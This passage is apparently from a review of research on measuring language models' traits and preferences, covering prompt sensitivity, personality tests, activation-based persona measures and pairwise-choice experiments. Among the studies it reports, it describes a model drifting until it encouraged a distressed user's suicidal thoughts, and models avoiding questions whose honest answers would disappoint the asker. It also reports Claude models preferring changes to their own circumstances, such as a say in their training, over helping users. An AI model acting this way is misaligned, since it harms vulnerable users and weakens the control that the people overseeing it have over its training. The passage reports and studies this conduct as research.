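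These percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already got wrong. They also depend on settings, and the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for whole families fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it did less reasoning before answering. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original prompts right. Each rater answered only once, so there is no human figure for consistency.

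### Rewording and reordering

Trivial changes to a question can alter a model's answers more when the question asks for an opinion, which has no correct answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the layout. The options ran from "very important" downwards or from "not at all important" upwards, and the model had to reply with either a number or the full text of an option. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so sampling can't explain much of the result.

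Every model's answers shifted significantly when the layout changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. A researcher who concluded from one layout that a model held Brazilian rather than German opinions might have matched the model to a different country after reversing the order of the answer options.

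In another, less direct test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which version they preferred. The ratings changed when the models had to give reasons first, when the scale had a different number of points, and when the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. But for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy, only the number of points on the scale had a significant effect. Since a model can be erratic about one trait and fairly steady about another, it isn't much use to call models "prompt-sensitive" in general.

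Omitting an option can matter as much as the order of the options. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also got an unequal ranking when the model had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons. The forced ranking reappeared in a second experiment, so it isn't just noise. Still, it is misleading to say that the model values some lives more, because it treats them equally whenever the format permits.

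People are steadier than this on some measures. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), human volunteers took standard personality tests and reworded versions of them. The ICC between versions ranged from 0.88 for agreeableness to 0.93 for openness, so people who scored as open on one version nearly always did on the other. The design of a rating scale can shift people's answers too, as Khan and colleagues point out, so a model doesn't need perfect invariance to count as having a trait.

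### Do personality tests work on models?

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) makes the best-known case for stable traits. The researchers gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The models also took 11 related tests, on subjects such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated everything under 1,250 combinations of 50 short biographies, five instructions and five answer formats.

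They then ran the checks that psychologists run on a new test. Reliability means that the items for one trait rise and fall together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of m items is:

α = m/(m − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Convergent validity means that two questionnaires agree about the same trait, as measured by the correlation between their scores. *RealBehavior* (2023) proposes the same calculation for language models and calls it "external consistency". It uses "behavioural consistency" for the correlation between a test score and some visible behaviour.

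GPT-4o did very well, with an average correlation of 0.90 between the two questionnaires. The largest Llama 2 model scored about 0.8 in its chat version and 0.00 in its base version, which had only been pretrained. Among the tuned models, larger ones generally did better.

This is weaker evidence for a fixed personality than it looks. A correlation needs scores that vary, and here they varied because the prompts did, including biographies that the model had to match. The 0.90 means that a prompt which raised GPT-4o's extraversion on one questionnaire also raised it on the other. A model could get that result by taking on a new personality with every biography, but not by keeping the same personality throughout, because its scores would then hardly vary. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic", and in a further experiment they raised and lowered the traits by adding adjectives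 such as "talkative" or "silent" to the prompt. For 11 of the 12 models tested, the correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. These results show that tuned models can play a character coherently, which is useful to an operator who writes the character, but they don't show that the model has a character of its own.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary system prompts instead of biographies and found that models answered consistently. Across three prompts, three temperatures and three runs, the Big Five answers of six small tuned models varied 40% less than those of their base versions. But the answers were a poor guide to behaviour. Twelve tuned models did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as turning over cards for points at the risk of a penalty, or answering a moral dilemma again after a user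 had disagreed. People's personality scores are linked to particular behaviour on such tasks, but only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant in the models. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached 82% and was the only one clearly above chance.

However, Han and colleagues fitted many of these links one model at a time, so they were comparing small differences in self-description between runs with small differences in behaviour. If training has made a model's self-description very stable, there is little variation to compare, and the analysis could miss a real trait. It would be fairer to ask whether models that describe themselves as agreeable give in to users more often than models that don't, but 12 models are too few to answer that.

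Their experiment with instructions avoids this problem because they created the variation on purpose. A prompt that told models to be agreeable sharply raised the agreeableness they reported, but had little or no reliable effect on whether they gave in to a user. In one comparison, the coefficients were 3.95 for the self-report and 0.03 for the behaviour. An operator who writes "you are warm and agreeable" into a system prompt will get a model that describes itself that way, but should test separately whether its behaviour changes.

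### Short answers, long answers and choices

Most tests ask a model for a letter or a number, but most users read paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. For the short answers, the model picked an action, and a rating algorithm from team video games worked out which of 301 values, such as privacy or courage, best explained its picks. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it favoured most, and that order gave the ranking of its values.

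The short and long rankings correlated only weakly, though post-training improved the match modestly. The long answers also differed from one another, with the five-argument version matching the 10- and 20-argument versions less well than those two matched each other. The models were more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about public controversies such as crime and automation.

Some of this weakness probably comes from noise in the measurements. Even if two rankings reflect exactly the same values, their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two rankings with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would reach only about 0.55. One of the five models, OLMo, gave quite different rankings when it wrote its long answers a second time. All five models had nine billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may do better.

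To compare stated principles with choices, Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, use a simple measure:

D = |Pr(A | context) − Pr(A)|

Pr(A) is how often the model endorses principle A across ten paraphrases of a general question, and Pr(A | context) is how often it follows A in concrete situations. For example, a model may answer that language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then choose "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse. D measures the deviation between the two rates, from 0 for no deviation to 1 for a complete reversal. Across 23 general questions, D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

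Those averages probably overstate the problem. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and has to say which of two women he likes. Most people may well put looks first even if Peter does not, but that pair of answers would count as a deviation.

Gu and colleagues put each prompt in a fresh session, because within one chat a model tends to match what it has already written. A user's report that a chatbot held the same opinion all evening in one chat may be weak evidence that the opinion is the model's own, because the chatbot's first answer was in its context every time it gave another.

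Some dispositions survive much tougher checks. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models each make 20,000 choices between pairs of films, with the order randomised. All eight favoured critically acclaimed films that few people have seen over blockbusters that critics ignored, and GPT-5.4 did so in 87.8% of such pairs. Each model's complete rankings from five separate rounds agreed closely. The ranking changed when the models were asked which film to recommend to a general audience, but a critic might change the list for that purpose too. The tendency is real, but these results don't show that it holds for every kind of question.

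### Measuring a persona inside the network

A developer can also look for a trait in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes each token. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do this with "persona vectors". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, it starts from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language. Software collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts:

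persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The result is a vector, which is a direction in the space of possible activations. The developer can monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations of a new response lie along that direction. The developer can also change the trait without retraining, by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is running. A negative multiple suppresses the trait.

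Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to a whole character, the helpful assistant that post-training produces. They told three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. Another model removed responses that were out of character. The researchers then used the average activations for each role as its position on a map.

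The roles differed most along one direction, with bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The models' default assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. This main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily dropped their identity as an AI and became the character in the prompt. When pushed further, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. These changes show that activations along the axis affect the models' behaviour.

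The axis also gives a reading for every turn of a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures from vulnerable users and pressure on the models to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping the activations, or holding them within a normal range along the axis, made harmful and bizarre responses less frequent without reducing the models' abilities.

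A personality profile built from single questions can be accurate and still not describe how a model behaves three hours into an emotional conversation. Only the context has changed, so a new chat should restore the default character. When a user reports that the model's character has drifted, a developer can run an equally long conversation about code. If the model stays in character there, the subject matters more than the length.

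The map's main directions also appeared in the one model that Lu and colleagues could check before post-training, so the range of characters seems to come from pretraining. Post-training makes one of these characters the default, but only loosely holds the model to it. Users sometimes feel that such conversations reveal a model's true self, but neither the consultant nor the mystic is more real than the other.

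The evidence covers three models, and the evidence of drift comes from conversations with simulated users. The directions on the map account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so a model's other habits could change considerably while its reading on the axis stays stable.

### Where a consistent habit comes from

Even a habit that persists across runs, wordings and long conversations may be something the developer trained on purpose. A model that stays polite under every rewording, for example, is probably doing what its developer wanted. Post-training is meant to produce a consistent assistant, and comparisons by Serapio-García and colleagues and by Han and colleagues suggest that it largely succeeds, since base models gave far less coherent or stable answers than post-trained ones.

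The habit may also come from the system prompt. A product that sends the same hidden instructions with every conversation will show the same habit to thousands of users, however they word their questions and whenever they ask. Their reports would agree, but the cause could be one line that the operator wrote. Researchers can test for this by running the model without that prompt, or with a different one. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models persisted under this test, but many reported habits have never been tested this way.

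A consistent tendency may also be common to all chatbots. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models from four developers choose from 200 possible requirements for a story. The models picked requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. Telling them to be creative cut their choices about character by 29% but left the preference for style unchanged. This stable preference gives almost no information about what distinguishes any one of those models, since similar training text or post-training could explain it. To call a trait a particular model's own, researchers have to give the same prompts to other models and show that the differences between models are larger than the differences between wordings.

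Whether a habit is emergent depends on what the developer intended, which none of these comparisons can show. Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed might pass every consistency test and still not be emergent, if someone had deliberately trained the model to look after people's sleep. The Anthropic employee's description of the habit as a tic is better evidence of the developer's intent than results from any number of rephrased prompts.

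## How are a model's preferences measured?

A preference means favouring one option over another, so a consistent habit is not necessarily a preference. Researchers measure preferences with a method from psychology and economics. They offer the model two options, make it pick one, repeat this with many other pairs, and check whether a single ranking explains the picks.

### From pairs of options to a ranking

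Suppose a researcher wants to rank 20 tasks, such as debugging a program, sorting a list of words and writing a poem, by how much a model prefers them. She describes them all in similar detail, since the model may otherwise pick the better description. The 20 tasks make 190 pairs. She presents each pair ten times in each order, always in a fresh conversation, and collects 3,800 choices. She then scores every task using some of the pairs and checks whether the scores predict the model's choices in the rest.

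A common way to calculate the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option i a score β_i, and adds a term α for any habit of picking whichever option comes first. When option i comes first, the probability that the language model picks it over option j is:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j + α))

When i comes second, α is subtracted instead of added. Software searches for the values of β and α that make the observed choices most likely. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

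Researchers often report the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, multiplying each β by 400/ln(10), or about 174. Apart from any effect of position, an option D points ahead of another wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). An option therefore wins about 97% of the time with a 600-point lead and about 76% with a 200-point lead.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used an older alternative, the Thurstonian model. It assumes that the value of an option (its "utility") varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ, and that the option with the higher value on the day wins:

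P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If two options have averages 1 apart and each has a spread of 1, the option with the higher average is preferred 76% of the time. With spreads of 0.25, it is preferred 99.8% of the time. Bradley–Terry assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, while the Thurstonian model can represent an option that the language model values erratically. This roughly doubles the number of quantities to estimate.

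Software can fit scores to any set of choices, even random ones, so the scores need to be tested on pairs left out of the fitting. The usual measure is the percentage of these pairs in which the model more often picked the higher-scoring option. Guessing gets 50%. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, required 85% before using the scores for anything else, and all 28 of their rankings passed. But a high percentage is easy to reach when many of the choices are obvious. Mazeika and colleagues' options, for example, include receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. A prediction also counts as correct if the scores imply a 99% preference but the model picked that option only 51% of the time.

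Comparing every pair in a long list takes many requests. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about every pair of 144 scenarios ten times, which took 102,960 requests. The 500 options in "Utility Engineering" make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million requests. Mazeika and colleagues instead started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the scores, and then added pairs whose options had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

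### When the first option always wins

If the researcher always lists the poem before the word list, a model that always takes the first option will choose the poem every time. That looks like a strong preference for the poem until she reverses the order and the model chooses the word list every time.

| How the model chooses | Poem chosen when listed first | Poem chosen when listed second | Average |
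|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always takes the poem | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards poems and towards the first option | 90% | 40% | 65% |

Averaging the two orders removes the false preference in the top row, but the result looks the same as random picking. In the bottom row, the average understates the preference. The Bradley–Terry formula does better because it uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the poem to the probability of not choosing it. The log-odds are 2.20 when the poem comes first and −0.41 when it comes second. Half their sum, 0.90, is the preference for the poem, and half their difference, 1.30, is the effect of being listed first. Without that effect, this model would choose the poem 71% of the time.

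Real models can have position biases much larger than this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimated α for 20 models. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between workplace tasks, its bias towards the first option was worth 964 Elo points, so it would pick the first of two equally liked tasks 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second option. Models that could reason before answering had an average bias of about 100 points on these tasks, compared with 417 for the others.

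When a model picks the same label even after the options are swapped, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow "neither". Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. When they raised the money to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. They also found that averaging results over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

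The car example is convincing for GPT-4o. The improvement in fit is weaker evidence, because their utility model has no term for position, and averaging would improve the fit whether the model was indifferent or careless. Indifference also can't explain a bias as large as Llama's. If the better task is 600 points ahead but is listed second, a 964-point bias towards the first option still makes Llama choose the worse task about 89% of the time. That bias probably has another cause, perhaps a failure to compare two long descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have smaller biases because they consider both options more fully.

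### What a lack of cycles shows

A set of choices is coherent if it contains few cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking can reproduce a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because the choices for the three pairs have eight equally likely combinations, and two of those are cycles (one in each direction).

A model's choices can be coherent even if they don't reflect a preference between the tasks. If the researcher lists the tasks in alphabetical order in every pair, a model that always takes the first option will choose debugging over sorting, debugging over writing and sorting over writing. It will produce no cycles, and the fitted scores will predict every held-out choice. If she randomises the order for each pair, the same model will produce cycles in about 25% of sets of three tasks. A model that always picks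 the longer description would be perfectly coherent in either design.

A high cycle rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time, as Bradley–Terry would predict from the first two rates. These preferences fit a single ranking, yet single answers will form a cycle in about 22% of triples, almost as often as random ones. If the two 60% figures rise to 95%, the cycle rate falls to about 0.5%. The cycle rate therefore depends on the strength of the preferences as well as their consistency, unless the researcher first averages many answers for each pair.

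### Coherent answers about imagined events

"Utility Engineering" measures stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to reply with "A" or "B", and their answers had no consequences.

Models that did better on the MMLU exam gave more decisive and coherent answers. The cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted utilities became steadily better at predicting held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This test is more demanding than counting cycles because it depends on the size of the gaps between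 utilities as well as their order.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different option labels, with typing errors, and in the middle of long software tasks. All of these variations still forced a choice. A utility should be steadier than one answer on a rating scale because it summarises many comparisons, with both orders averaged. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding by Khan and colleagues that changes in layout shifted models' answers to opinion surveys.

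Forcing a choice matters most for the best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o never gave that ratio as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve for each country X, where N is the number of lives saved:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

They then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reached the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the ratio of those numbers is e to the power of (the difference in b)/a. A model that barely distinguishes saving 10 people from saving 100 has a small a, so even a slight preference for one country produces a large ratio. GPT-4o took the neutral option whenever Khan and colleagues offered one, so "ten to one" describes the curves better than it describes what GPT-4o would do.

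A coherent ranking can also come from a character other than the model's default one. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians. The correlation between its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, compared with 0.13 between its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump.

### Making the model do what it chose

Wang and colleagues studied revealed preferences by having models write "A" or "B" on the first line and then do the task they had picked. They point out that the concrete dilemmas Gu and colleagues used, such as steering a trolley, were still hypothetical by this standard. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three experiments.

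The first is close to the test needed to check complaints that ChatGPT was lazy. Each model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Sizes mostly ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160, and each model made 900 choices.

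A general preference for short tasks would show up in both tedious and creative tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the probability of choosing the shorter version over a range of output lengths, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap grew with capability, measured by an index that combines several benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

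Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model that has learned to avoid errors would make the same choices. Their tedious tasks all have right answers, unlike creative tasks such as writing crossword clues, where a weak result isn't an error. A list of 160 temperature conversions, for example, offers 160 chances to make a mistake. A tedious task without right answers, such as writing 80 nearly identical product descriptions, would help separate the two explanations.

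In the second experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. Quora users had written 180 of the questions, which fell into nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Wang and colleagues based the other 20 on the models' own writing. They asked every model to write about a topic of its choice, then had Llama 3.3 70B write casual questions that might prompt such essays. For example, one question was what is so special about fungi that scientists are only now discovering "all this cool stuff" about them.

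Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points. Rankings were similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs.

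"Leisure" is a misleading name for the top category because it describes where the questions came from. The question about fungi would also fit among the requests to explain a concept. The result shows that models tend to choose questions whose answers resemble what they write without instructions. Free writing and forced choice agree, which makes this tendency harder to dismiss as an effect of either format. But both might only reflect which kinds of text the models produce most readily.

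Wang and colleagues then widened the set to 514 questions and had the models label each one on 15 features, to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Obscene questions lost 463 points, and those with a high risk of harm lost 120. Questions that a model thought it could answer very helpfully gained 204. A question lost 310 points if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question without that problem about 14% of the time.

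Wang and colleagues call this last effect "covert sycophancy", meaning that the model has stopped flattering people and instead avoids questions where honesty would disappoint them. The avoidance appeared in all 20 models, and the main pattern remained when the researchers replaced each model's own labels with the majority's. It is less clear whether the avoidance is sycophancy, because the model could answer something else in the experiment and nobody was left without a reply. Chatbot users normally ask one question at a time, so the worrying behaviour would be an evasive answer, which these choices don't measure.

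The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic workplace tasks. Each model chose between tasks from different sectors and began work. The researchers cut the output off at 300 tokens to save money, a limit the models had no way to detect. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, while property, retail and finance ranked near the bottom. The models' preferences agreed less here, with a median correlation of 0.53.

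More capable models also had stronger preferences and, when choosing questions, fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with the capability index). These findings partly overlap, because stronger preferences by themselves produce fewer cycles. Position bias also affects the results, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices. When they excluded models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and for workplace tasks it was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). They prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that choices driven by position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for measuring how reliably a model chooses, but much of the trend for workplace tasks may show only that more capable models are less affected by the order of the options. They also mention concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in revealed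 preferences.

### Does training explain the preferences?

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent because training does not obviously explain them. Developers want models that will do tedious work and often reward them for it. They have no commercial reason to produce a model that would rather discuss silence than fix a computer, or one that dislikes property management.

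This is a reasonable argument that nobody wanted these preferences, but a weaker one that training didn't cause them, because Wang and colleagues couldn't see the training data or the rewards. They acknowledge that they also had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell which preferences existed before post-training. The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models would easily have passed their test until OpenAI examined its own rewards and found the cause there.

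Some of the preferences also have plausible explanations in training. Rewards for correct answers could teach a model to prefer short lists of checkable items. Human raters tend to mark down unwelcome answers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training made sycophancy less visible, which would make the avoidance a product of training. The agreement between models from ten providers also supports this explanation. The companies train on similar text with similar methods, and they are unlikely to have separately decided that their models should avoid ethical judgments about strangers' lives.

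The aversion to tedium and the liking for "leisure" questions probably count as emergent, since nobody seems to have trained them deliberately. The preference against obscene or harmful questions probably doesn't, because developers train for it on purpose. But none of the experiments shows that a preference arose independently of what training rewarded.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Developers can compare a model's choices with what they tried to teach it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 3,600 tasks. Another model wrote the tasks, and Anthropic based 3,170 of them on common kinds of real use. The rest covered special subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that let Mythos Preview choose its own topic. Mythos Preview saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred.

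Anthropic compared tasks in a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs options with similar records so far. If every task appears once per round, 50 rounds give 90,000 comparisons, about 1.4% of the nearly 6.5 million possible pairs. Most comparisons are between closely matched tasks, where a choice provides the most information.

Mythos Preview preferred tasks that another model had rated as helpful, harmless and difficult. Its favourites included inventing languages and imaginary worlds. To find out why, Anthropic changed the tasks and tested them again. Inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology was just as popular as inventing languages, while writing a simple vocabulary list was much less popular. The model therefore seems to favour these tasks for their complexity and novelty, which a ranking of the original tasks alone could not have shown.

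Anthropic also reworded the question. Asking which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging, or saying that other agents would do the leftover tasks, produced rankings that had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with one another and with the original ranking. Asking which task was most helpful produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's preferences. Noise can't explain the drop, since the other rankings agreed much more closely. Mythos Preview, for instance, chose to develop an art installation about an animal's senses over a cheap water filter, although it described the filter as more useful.

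Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) adds a more controlled test. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty or stakes, and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of reference tasks. Opus 5 chose tasks more often as they became harder, up to a point, and then less often. A single correlation with difficulty would have hidden this pattern. By contrast, it chose tasks more often as they became more generative, across the whole range. In a separate tournament with 3,640 tasks, the agreement between its ranking and Mythos 5's was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for Opus 4.8's.

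Most of the tasks Opus 5 avoided were harmful, and earlier Claude models avoided them too. At least 80% of its 50 least preferred tasks were in the bottom tenth for each of the other models tested. Since Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm, this part of the ranking is mainly a check on that training. The top of the ranking is more informative about the individual model. For example, Opus 5 favoured tightly constrained puzzles, while Sonnet 5 favoured urgent everyday problems, such as fixing a program before a deadline. Such profiles go out of date quickly. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks later.

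Both cards also describe hypothetical trades between being helpful and changing the model's own circumstances, for example by giving it a say in its training. Mythos Preview chose the change over saving a user several hours in 59% of cases under a neutral prompt, and in 83% when the prompt began by saying the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The choice therefore depended heavily on who seemed to be asking, but rewording the question seldom changed it. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, only 8% of the answers disagreed with the majority.

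A forced choice ranks the options as the model understands them, which may differ from what the researchers meant. When Anthropic offered Opus 5 a choice between a benefit to itself and preventing harm to a user, it sometimes reasoned that it would refuse to cause harm anyway, so it could take the benefit without the user being harmed. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule out this reading. When the choice was between a change to its circumstances and helpfulness, Opus 5 chose the change 41% of the time, but in 68% of those responses it argued that the change would also benefit users. Without those responses, the figure was 26%. Researchers who collect only the letters "A" and "B" would miss these differences in interpretation.

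Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview calls the model's preferences about its circumstances "emergent with respect to our training process", because the company did not directly train them. The developer's account is better evidence of emergence than an outsider's failure to think of a cause. Training could still have caused the preferences indirectly, and the same card attributes the model's frequent doubts about its own experiences to training data about its character.

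### Judging what someone else would pay

Language models also make choices for other people. A travel assistant, for instance, might use a customer's description of what they like to estimate how much they would pay for each flight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could explain such estimates.

Suppose the model estimates that a customer would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. The customer would gain $100 from X and $150 from Y. If asked what change in Y's price would make the two equally attractive, the model should answer that it would have to rise by $50. In general, an offer is worth U(x) − p, where U(x) is what the item is worth to the customer and p is its price, and all of the model's answers should follow from the same U.

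Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions of these two kinds about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. They tested nine descriptions of a customer's preferences separately. For five of the models, no set of values fitted the average answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted for four of them. The best-fitting values left an error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different structure.

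Repeating the questions wouldn't remove these errors, because they are differences between averages. The two ways of comparing a pair of offers gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers, so the customer's booking would depend on which method the software used. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the models may be no worse than the customers they represent, but Ford and colleagues did not test people.

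These results are compatible with the evidence that models' own choices are coherent. Ford and colleagues measured how well a model estimates somebody else's wishes, and a model could be poor at that while always choosing debugging over sorting when the choice is its own. They also tested amounts, whereas counting cycles tests only order. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay $50 more for Y than for X, $50 more for Z than for Y, and $70 more for Z than for X. The order contains no cycle, but the amounts are inconsistent because the last figure should be $100. A model's own choices might also fail a test this strict. The gambles in "Utility Engineering" come closest to such a test, and even there the largest models only came nearer to the right values.

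## Do measured preferences predict anything else about the model?

A coherent ranking may show only that a model answers choice questions in an orderly way. A model trained on a lot of text about what people value can rank outcomes by how good they sound, just as it can rank cities by population, and the ranking need not affect anything else it does. As a control in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank 36 possible donation recipients alphabetically as well as by preference. The alphabetical rankings were nearly perfect and unrelated to the preferences, which shows that a model can rank options consistently without preferring the ones it ranks highest.

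To show that a preference ranking reflects more than the model's answers to choice questions, researchers need evidence from outside those questions. They can test whether the ranking predicts the model's other behaviour, agrees with the model's descriptions of itself, and matches something they can measure inside the network.

### Working for a preferred prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first ranked outcomes by preference for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

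Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, translations from Chinese, and incident postmortems, which explain why something like a computer system failed. The prompt presented each task as a competition and named a prize, which was something a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for a prize from the top third of its own ranking, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and once for a prize from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the prizes, and the majority verdict decided which entry was better.

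Entries written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons, leaving out ties. The same procedure found clear differences when Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt:

| Comparison | Average share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against unpreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
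| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred prize. An appeal to the model to use all the care it could and not settle for adequate work succeeded in 25 of the 28.

The effort condition makes the first row informative. Without it, we couldn't rule out that the models were already writing as well as they could every time, or that the judges were unable to tell good work from better. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' own post about the project, reports that they met the first problem when they began with standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Even their strongest appeal for effort did not raise the scores. A preferred prize was unlikely to raise them either, so a null result on those tests would have been uninformative. The researchers therefore switched to writing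 tasks on which effort made a difference.

However, an appeal for effort is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The models probably did not ignore the sentence about what a sponsor would fund, because their work got worse when the same part of the prompt offered a harmful prize, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups.

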